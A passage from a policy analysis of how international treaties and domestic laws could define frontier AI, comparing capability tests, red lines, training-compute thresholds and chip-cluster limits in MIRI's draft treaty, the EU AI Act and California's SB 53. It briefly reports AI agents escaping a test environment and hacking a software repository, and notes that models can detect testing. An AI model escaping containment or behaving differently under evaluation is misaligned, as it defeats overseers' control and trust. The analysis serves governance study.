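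The two tests also differ if progress stops. Suppose nobody beats the score of 80, and in 2028 a rival releases a model that equals it. The new model passes the test in *Frontier AI Auditing* because it matches the best model. It fails the Forum's test because it does not outperform the older model, although the two may be equally dangerous. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on time would cover very few systems if progress slowed. They chose such a test to keep attention on capabilities instead of inputs, but concede that regulators often find inputs easier to use.

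Anthropic has since adopted a relative test for its own research. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it announced on 30 November 2026 that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic can apply this rule to itself because it knows what its unreleased models can do. A government would need access to several companies' secret models to know where the frontier was.

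### Defining superintelligence by its effect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by two of the institute's researchers. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

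This definition names exactly what the drafters fear, and no change in technology would make it obsolete. But no one can safely test whether a system meets it. An inspector could therefore never confirm that one did, and a government accused of building such a system could always reply that its system was not that capable.

The drafters dealt with this by adding a presumption. The treaty would set numerical limits on AI development, and anyone who exceeded them without permission from the treaty's agency "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. START I made a similar presumption about large bombers, but the owner could rebut it with evidence. MIRI's definition doesn't let a developer rebut the presumption by proving that its project was harmless. In practice, legality would depend on the numerical limits, and the definition by outcome would explain why those limits existed. The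 drafters would accept covering some harmless projects because they think missing a single dangerous one could kill everyone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed human intelligence as another standard on the day of Anthropic's announcement. They argued for limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed it, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. Human intelligence is a steadier standard than the best model of the day, but current models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A treaty would therefore have to name the tasks used for comparison, and choosing them would raise the same problems as choosing red lines.

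### Two models under six definitions

Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on genetic sequences. It cannot answer a question in English, but it is better than any general-purpose model at designing viruses that spread easily. Suppose also that a general-purpose model released eighteen months ago, which led the field for its first three months, can guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

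| Definition | Virus-design model | Older general model |
|---|---|---|
| General models that could be dangerous (2023 white paper) | No | Yes |
| Red line against help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley wording, with a moving bar | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum's 12-month test | No | No |
| No more than a year behind the best | No | No |
| Superintelligence in MIRI's draft | No | No |

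Only the red line covers both models. Every relative definition stops covering the older model, although it can still help a novice as much as it could when it was released. The virus-design model fails most of the tests because it is not general, although generality has little bearing on how many people its viruses could kill. Brundage and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough for a model to be covered. One would measure general ability, and the others would cover risks in particular areas such as biology.

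### Knowing before the training run

Nobody can test a model before it exists. Anderljung and colleagues considered this a serious problem because they wanted developers to know in advance whether the rules would apply to a planned model. They found no rigorous way to predict dangerous abilities before training.

One option is to use models already known to be safe as a yardstick. If testers have found model A harmless, a government could exempt any planned model that is expected to perform worse than A and cover any that might perform better. The exempt range would grow as testers cleared more models. But a planned model might use less computation than A and still be more capable, because of a new algorithm or better data. To judge that, officials would need details that companies guard closely.

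Developers can also try to forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones. This is easier if abilities grow smoothly. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, review evidence that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, along with the counter-argument that the jumps come partly from how researchers score the tests. A simple calculation shows how scoring could do this. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every step right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from

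0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11% to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Progress that looks steady when testers record each step looks like a leap when they record only finished tasks. If the counter-argument is right, measuring the steps carefully could give governments some warning. The leap would still matter to them because a terrorist needs a finished weapon.

If forecasts fail, the alternative is to test in stages. Ravindran and colleagues conclude that if no one can tell from small models what larger ones will do, each step up in scale needs its own tests and audits. Evaluators could also test the copies of a model that developers save during training, and recommend stopping partway. But by then someone could steal the partly trained model or finish training it elsewhere.

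This objection is therefore a strong one against using capability alone to decide which training runs may start, but a much weaker one against using it to decide which models a company may release or use internally, because evaluators can test models that already exist.

### When the line moves with the leader

A relative line needs no revision, since it rises whenever someone builds a better model. That makes it useful for deciding which models to test, because evaluators are scarce and usually understand the newest models least. An early definition that Anderljung and colleagues quote reflects this reasoning. It covered models that were both close to the best and different from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities.

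A relative line works badly for a ban. Some model is always the most advanced, so if a treaty prohibited "the most advanced models" and governments destroyed them, the next best would become illegal. The parties could avoid this by fixing the comparison to a particular date, but the line would then be absolute and would need revising like any other absolute line.

It also lets one country's companies change another country's obligations. When an American company releases a better model, a French one may stop counting as frontier a year later, even though it is no safer than before.

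Supporters of a moving line can reply that older models become less dangerous as defenders get better tools. That may be true of cyberattacks, where a newer model can find and repair the flaws an older one would exploit. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people remain vulnerable to a pathogen until someone develops, makes and distributes a vaccine or treatment. A treaty could keep every covered model on its list until testers cleared it. This would stop dangerous models from dropping off the list, but the list would grow every year.

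### Turning a red line into a test

A drafter who writes "no help with biological weapons" has to decide how much help counts, who receives it and what they could have done without it, because even a chatbot that explains how viruses reproduce gives a little help. AI companies have had to answer these questions for their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these policies, nine of which included capability thresholds.

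OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Fixing the year is a good idea because if evaluators compared each model with last year's chatbots, every model might look like a small improvement, even if the total gain was enormous.

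Evaluators can use an uplift trial to test whether a model meets this kind of threshold. They give one group of novices the model and another group ordinary tools, have both attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, and compare the results. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. The model has multiplied the success rate by 2.5, but it is unclear whether that counts as "meaningful". Parties to a treaty would need to agree on a figure, and on how well success at the stand-in predicts success at the dangerous procedure.

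The Chinese and Western scientists' line on cyberattacks has the same difficulty. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The scientists set no figure for "serious financial losses", so governments could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the agents had crossed the line.

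Tests are also more reliable for showing that a model has an ability than for showing that it lacks one. A model may fail because evaluators gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem by judging unlisted ballistic missiles by their longest test flight. An AI agreement could likewise use the best result anyone has obtained from a model in an agreed set of tests. Governments could then cite a record of results in disputes, but developers hoping to stay below the threshold would have a reason to avoid difficult tests or put less effort into them.

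Experts tend to favour capability thresholds despite these problems. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.13 for having capability thresholds, 1.01 for red lines and only 0.28 for thresholds based on training compute. But they agreed even more strongly, at 1.21, that the limits of existing tests made capability thresholds hard to set and apply. They agreed most strongly, at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

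The survey is useful but dated, and more than half of those invited did not take part. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also defined a capability threshold as a combination of abilities and adequate safeguards, while a red line applied regardless of safeguards. Supporting capability thresholds in this sense therefore does not mean supporting a ban on a model because of what it can do.

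### The leaders' call and the Paris meeting

Heads of government took up capability thresholds on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 first signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, according to Hindustan Times (2026). ChannelNews reported in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) that India was also absent, and that Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

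The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

They gave no thresholds and did not define frontier AI. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The new institution would have no equivalent of that agency's significant quantities until governments negotiated one. But its thresholds would only trigger a meeting, and governments can tolerate more errors in such a threshold than in one that makes a model illegal, so a rough threshold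 might be good enough to start with.

Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council a narrower start, with agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. That ban would apply to what people do with AI, so its drafters would not need to define frontier AI. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what the leading models can do.

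France gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November. Britain's leader, the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call, whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. "Most advanced" is a relative term, but the evaluations will focus on dangers that don't depend on how a model ranks against others, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do, governments could compare models on the same tests before they have to agree on a threshold.

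## Defining frontier AI by training compute and hardware

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the main draft treaties try to prevent dangerous models by limiting training compute. Some drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state this preference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a revised version of MIRI's draft treaty.

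### Why drafters count operations

A developer knows roughly how much computation a large training run will take before it starts, because it has to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the request of the state's governor, lists this as one strength of using training compute as a threshold. It adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that the companies running the data centres may be able to check a developer's figure.

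Large runs also need scarce equipment. Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Anyone can copy software and send it across a border at almost no cost, but AI chips are expensive and very hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and depends on a single supplier for its lithography machines. The comparison with uranium fits the chips better than the computation, because inspectors cannot reliably tell from a finished model how much computation went into training it.

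A numerical threshold also narrows disputes. Two governments may never agree on whether a model gives terrorists "meaningful" help, but neither can deny that a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds a limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Governments can still disagree about measurement once a number is fixed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, and the two sides argued about how to calculate an explosion's size from seismic readings.

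*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability tests find only the dangers testers think to look for, while a limit on compute covers a large model whatever its capabilities turn out to be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that smaller developers benefit because they avoid the regulatory burden if their training runs stay below the limit.

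### How to work out a model's training compute

For each token in the training data, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. This is where the 6 in the usual formula comes from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

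6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same total can be estimated from the hardware. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of time on H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the maximum. That gives

30.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

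The second estimate is about 16% higher, which matters little when the proposed thresholds are at least ten times apart. An inspector with access to a data centre's records could therefore check a developer's declaration without seeing the model, provided the records exist. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they use.

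A treaty also has to define an operation. Chips can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and do more operations per second with shorter ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading most of the work in a modern run would not count. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

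### From 10²¹ to 10²⁷

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set compute thresholds, and the others focus on verification without specifying numbers. The table below shows those four and an earlier draft treaty by Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote the 2025 plan *A Narrow Path*. Some of the proposals also limit processing speed, which the table shows as a number of H100s.

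| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence, approval or registration above | Limits on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above about 10,000 H100s, licence above about 100 |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above about 100,000 H100s, registration above about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
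| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100s only at declared sites |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is doubtful. *How to Catch a GPU* lists 10²⁵ as the threshold for a ban, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers. But the 2025 paper gives 10²⁵ as a figure that other proposals often cite, and describes it as a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. The European Union and California also have thresholds, of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ respectively, but use them to impose duties on developers, not bans.

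The limits in these proposals differ widely. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 38 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. Under Aguirre's plan or *A Narrow Path*, the same training run would need registration or a licence but would use less than 4% of the permitted maximum.

The proposals differ partly because their caps serve different purposes. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on strict legal liability and licensing to control weaker systems. He concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt civilisation unless the cap is quite low. His figure would also have required little change from companies when he published it in early 2025, because no developer was known to have reached 10²⁷. MIRI's researchers want to stop progress short of superintelligence altogether, so they combine a much lower cap with a ban on research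 that would make training more efficient.

They also differ over how much margin for error to leave. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Researchers can use formulas called scaling laws to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but nobody can reliably infer from this what dangerous abilities the model will have, and the forecasts hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard. This uncertainty is a good reason to set a low limit, but it does not show that the limit should be 10²⁴ instead of 10²³ or 10²⁵.

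A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, but gives this less weight than safety.

Miotti's numbers have changed most. *Taking control* (2025), first posted in October 2023, recommended a cap of 10²⁴, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. He cited forecasts of human-level AI within a few years and GPT-4's high scores in professional exams. This evidence suggested that danger might be near, but it did not show why the cap should be 10²⁴ rather than some other number. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twenty times the proposed cap.

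By 2025, the compute threshold in Miotti's proposed ban had risen a thousandfold, even though he had predicted in his draft treaty that dangerous AI would need less compute over time. A likely reason is that many companies had already passed the old threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Similarly, the naval powers set their threshold at 10,000 tons in 1922 partly to suit cruisers that Britain already had.

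### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train several models that were near the frontier in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. At 2025 prices, a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier because better algorithms would probably make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a few years later more capable.

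A developer would have to declare any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over the code and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. Scher and colleagues think models trained with so little compute have so far been harmless, and they wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident. Miotti's 2023 threshold for regulation was lower, at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would reach in about a month.

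The separate limit of 10²³ deals with models that already exist. Many developers have published models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty can recall every copy. It can still restrict further training, which lawyers and engineers call post-training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10²³ FLOP pays for about 41 billion more tokens, because

10²³ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 41 billion

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft would block the largest fine-tuning runs and allow many smaller ones. The developer would not have to report fine-tuning on up to about 4 billion tokens.

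### Sixteen chips

Computing operations can't be observed from outside a building, so the draft also restricts hardware that could perform too many of them. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it. Clusters are therefore the easiest of the treaty's covered objects to count. Restricting them also supports the limit on training, because chips outside monitored facilities would take a long time to complete an illegal run.

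Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed do

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that rate they would need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues less cautiously assumed 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, and 50% use.

| Line in MIRI's draft | 16-bit numbers, 40% use | 8-bit numbers, 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed (10²² FLOP) | 18 days | 7 days |
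| Ban on further training (10²³ FLOP) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Ban on any training run (10²⁴ FLOP) | 5 years | 2 years |

The hardware limit protects the main ban well because few developers would spend two to five years training one model on old chips. It protects the ban on further training much less, because a group could download a powerful published model and break that ban in a few months with equipment that nobody monitors.

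Drafters could lower the chip limit, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight. The earlier version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It describes sixteen as twice the number that the accompanying book called clearly safe.

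That earlier version had no memory test. Scher and colleagues added one to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit as a possible response to distributed training. If that fails, the next step it suggests is to cover smaller clusters, which would require more intrusive tracking of chips.

Parts of this structural definition are functional. The draft counts chips "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection, and includes hardware designed for other purposes if someone can effectively repurpose it for AI. These phrases stop a developer from evading the definition by dividing a cluster between two buildings or relabelling its chips. They also reintroduce disputes about how hardware is used, which a numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

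### A deliberately broad definition of AI

The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in physical, social or cyber domains. Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from a US bill that would protect AI whistleblowers. The definition could cover a spellchecker, for example, and they acknowledge that it may be too broad.

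They kept it broad because they expect the technology to change. If a treaty covered only large language models, or only machine learning, researchers might continue towards superintelligence by developing another kind of AI that did not meet the definition. The Biological Weapons Convention is broad for a similar reason.

The treaty's broad definition of AI does little harm in the articles that limit training, because the compute thresholds exclude almost everything harmless. A spellchecker may count as AI, but training one doesn't require 10²² operations. The broad definition is also of limited use in these articles, because a new method that needed very little computation would meet it and still fall below every threshold. The treaty would then have to rely on its ban on research and its general prohibition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a method would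 probably require changes to the agreement and make it much harder to enforce.

### What counts as one run

Suppose a developer wants to give a published model 10²⁴ operations of further training, ten times the limit. It could divide the work into twelve stages, each slightly below 10²³. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, but neither that definition nor the article on the limits has a rule for adding successive runs together. Inspectors would probably notice, because each stage would need their approval. To avoid the inspectors, the developer would have to divide the work into more than a hundred stages below 10²², all on unmonitored chips.

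The draft is also unclear about new models. It defines post-training as any run after pretraining, which seems to allow a developer 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and up to 10²³ more for each later run. According to the notes, the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. An interpreter could use that purpose to resolve the doubt, but it would be safer to add a clause that counts all of a new model's training towards one total.

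Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that even if chips counted their own operations, a developer could evade a compute limit by dividing a large run into many small ones, each below the cap on an individual chip. They describe a proposal in which secure processors pass along a running total of operations with each intermediate result. Anyone could then trace a finished model back to its random starting point and add up the operations. The hardware for this is still years away.

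Aguirre gives the most thorough rule for which compute to count. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he includes every computation that could have changed a model's output. A fine-tuned model's total includes all the compute used to train the original model, plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. If a large model generates the training data for a small one (distillation), the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one.

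The two rules can give very different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write training data for a smaller model, which it then trains with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under MIRI's definition, the smaller model has used half of the permitted amount, because writing the data did not optimise any parameters. Under Aguirre's rule, its total is more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the compute used to train Llama also counts. That would be far above MIRI's limit if the limit were applied to his total. His rule is better at identifying small models whose abilities come from a large one. However, MIRI's draft gives inspectors access to the training data and limits monitored runs to approved techniques, so inspectors could still object to the smaller model's training.

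Aguirre's rule is harder to apply, however. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, and a developer that collects it cannot know how much compute went into each page. He stops counting wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the material, so parties would have to agree on what counts as significant. He also leaves out trial models that people judged failures and discarded, so if an engineer picked the best of fifty trials, only that one would count, whereas all fifty might count if software picked it.

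### Who else a compute limit catches

*The California Report* warns that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. A single number can therefore be too strict for one field and too loose for another. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence, which comes to

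6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI's draft would have banned that run, while every other current proposal in the table would have allowed it, most without requiring registration. Whether the ban would be a mistake depends on what such models can do. Biologists use them to study disease, but a model that designs dangerous viruses might need no more compute. The draft's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, but it would again have to judge purpose or capability.

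The hardware limit affects more organizations that are not developing frontier AI. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so weather services and physics laboratories would have to declare their machines even if they never trained a model. A university department with three ordinary AI servers of eight chips each would also be over the limit. The department would not necessarily lose access to its chips, because the draft lets owners use them remotely after moving them to a monitored site.

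Read literally, the limit could even cover an internet café. It is set at 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the best gaming graphics cards have at least 24 gigabytes each. A café with 54 computers that each have one of these cards would exceed the limit if the cards count as hardware that someone could repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues did not want to burden consumers and left the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exclude the café. But if the annex excluded all gaming cards, a developer could buy thousands of them without any counting toward the limit.

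### What happens after training

A limit on training does not cover the computation people use when they run a finished model, even though a model often does better when it works longer on a problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute used in running the model)

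Because the score uses logarithms, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to it. If the two weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score by using ten times as much compute when it runs. But the weights would have to come from experiments, and they might differ between tasks. A developer also controls only the training compute before release, since customers decide how long to run the model.

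Aguirre covers this period by limiting both how fast a model may run and the total compute that goes into its answers. MIRI's draft instead relies on preventing dangerous models from being built. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would need much more invasive controls.

According to *The Closing Window*, a treaty based on training-compute thresholds works only if training an advanced model requires large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the threshold remains safe. If either condition fails, developers could comply with every numerical limit in the treaty and still produce a dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends using thresholds only to identify models that may be highly capable, then applying other rules to how people use those models.

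## Combined tests, and rules for developers or conduct

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold as a first filter, as *Beyond Training* recommends. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Other writers want rules for the companies that build advanced AI, or for particular things that people and governments do with it, instead of a definition of the model.

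### The European Union's presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Officials can measure these capabilities with benchmarks, but only once the model exists. The Act therefore also presumes, in the provision reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

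Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the threshold. A company can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the standard as relative, so the company has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Meta could probably show this for Llama 3.1 405B by late 2026, more than two years after its release.

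A model can also meet the legal test with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold, but it would count if its capabilities matched those of the best models. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. *Legal Considerations* notes that they also include test results and the number of users. A moderately capable model could therefore qualify because many businesses depend on it.

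Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

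The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit that small cannot examine every model, and the compute threshold gives it a quick way to decide where to look first.

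### California's two conditions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a structural test of the model with a test of its developer. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages, as it could under MIRI's draft treaty.

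California's SB 53 requires every company that trains a frontier model to publish a basic report when it releases one, and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law places further duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

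A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The EU covers a model that meets any one of its tests, while California applies its strictest duties only to a company that meets both conditions. The table compares the results for four imaginary developers.

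| Developer's yearly revenue | Its only model | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | General, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | All duties |
| $50 million | General, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | General, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as capable as the best | Covered by the capability test | No duties |
| $50 million | DNA only, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably not covered | No duties |

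President Biden's 2023 executive order gave DNA models their own threshold. *Legal Considerations* quotes the order's thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times the lower figure, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before the Arc Institute released the model.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, first joined its tests with "or" and later with "and". In May 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computation that it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained on that scale. *Legal Considerations* explains that the second test was there to cover efficient later models. Joining the tests with "or" reduced the risk of missing dangerous models. The final version dropped the second test and required a covered model to have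 cost more than $100 million to train, as well as exceeding the compute threshold, which protected developers of cheaper models.

### What a treaty could borrow

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the EU's AI Act combines a broad legal test with a measurable feature that determines where officials look first. Under START I, any bomber above a certain size was similarly presumed to be a heavy bomber. This approach would suit an AI treaty, which could treat every model above a compute threshold as frontier AI until its developer showed otherwise.

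However, someone has to judge the developer's evidence. In the EU, the Commission does this, and a company can challenge its decision in court. The United States and China have no judge whom both accept. Under START I, the owner of a large aircraft had to satisfy the other side about how far it could fly. An American company trying to satisfy Chinese officials that its model was harmless would have to reveal much more, and the officials might gain from remaining unconvinced. A joint technical body could decide instead, if both governments agreed not to veto findings about their own companies.

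Designation depends even more on a trusted regulator, because officials can use it against a model below the threshold. A treaty could leave designation out and accept missing some efficient models.

A treaty could copy SB 53's rule for adding up training compute and its practice of counting affiliates together. The law also requires the yearly review to consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Treaty drafters could use the same criteria. The revenue test is harder to transfer, because it relies on audited accounts and on courts that can demand to see them.

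Both laws also exempt much government activity. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A legislature can make this exception because it has other ways to control its own army, but a treaty between military rivals that made it would not cover the activities that worry them most.

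### Defining the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that domestic law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. They wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

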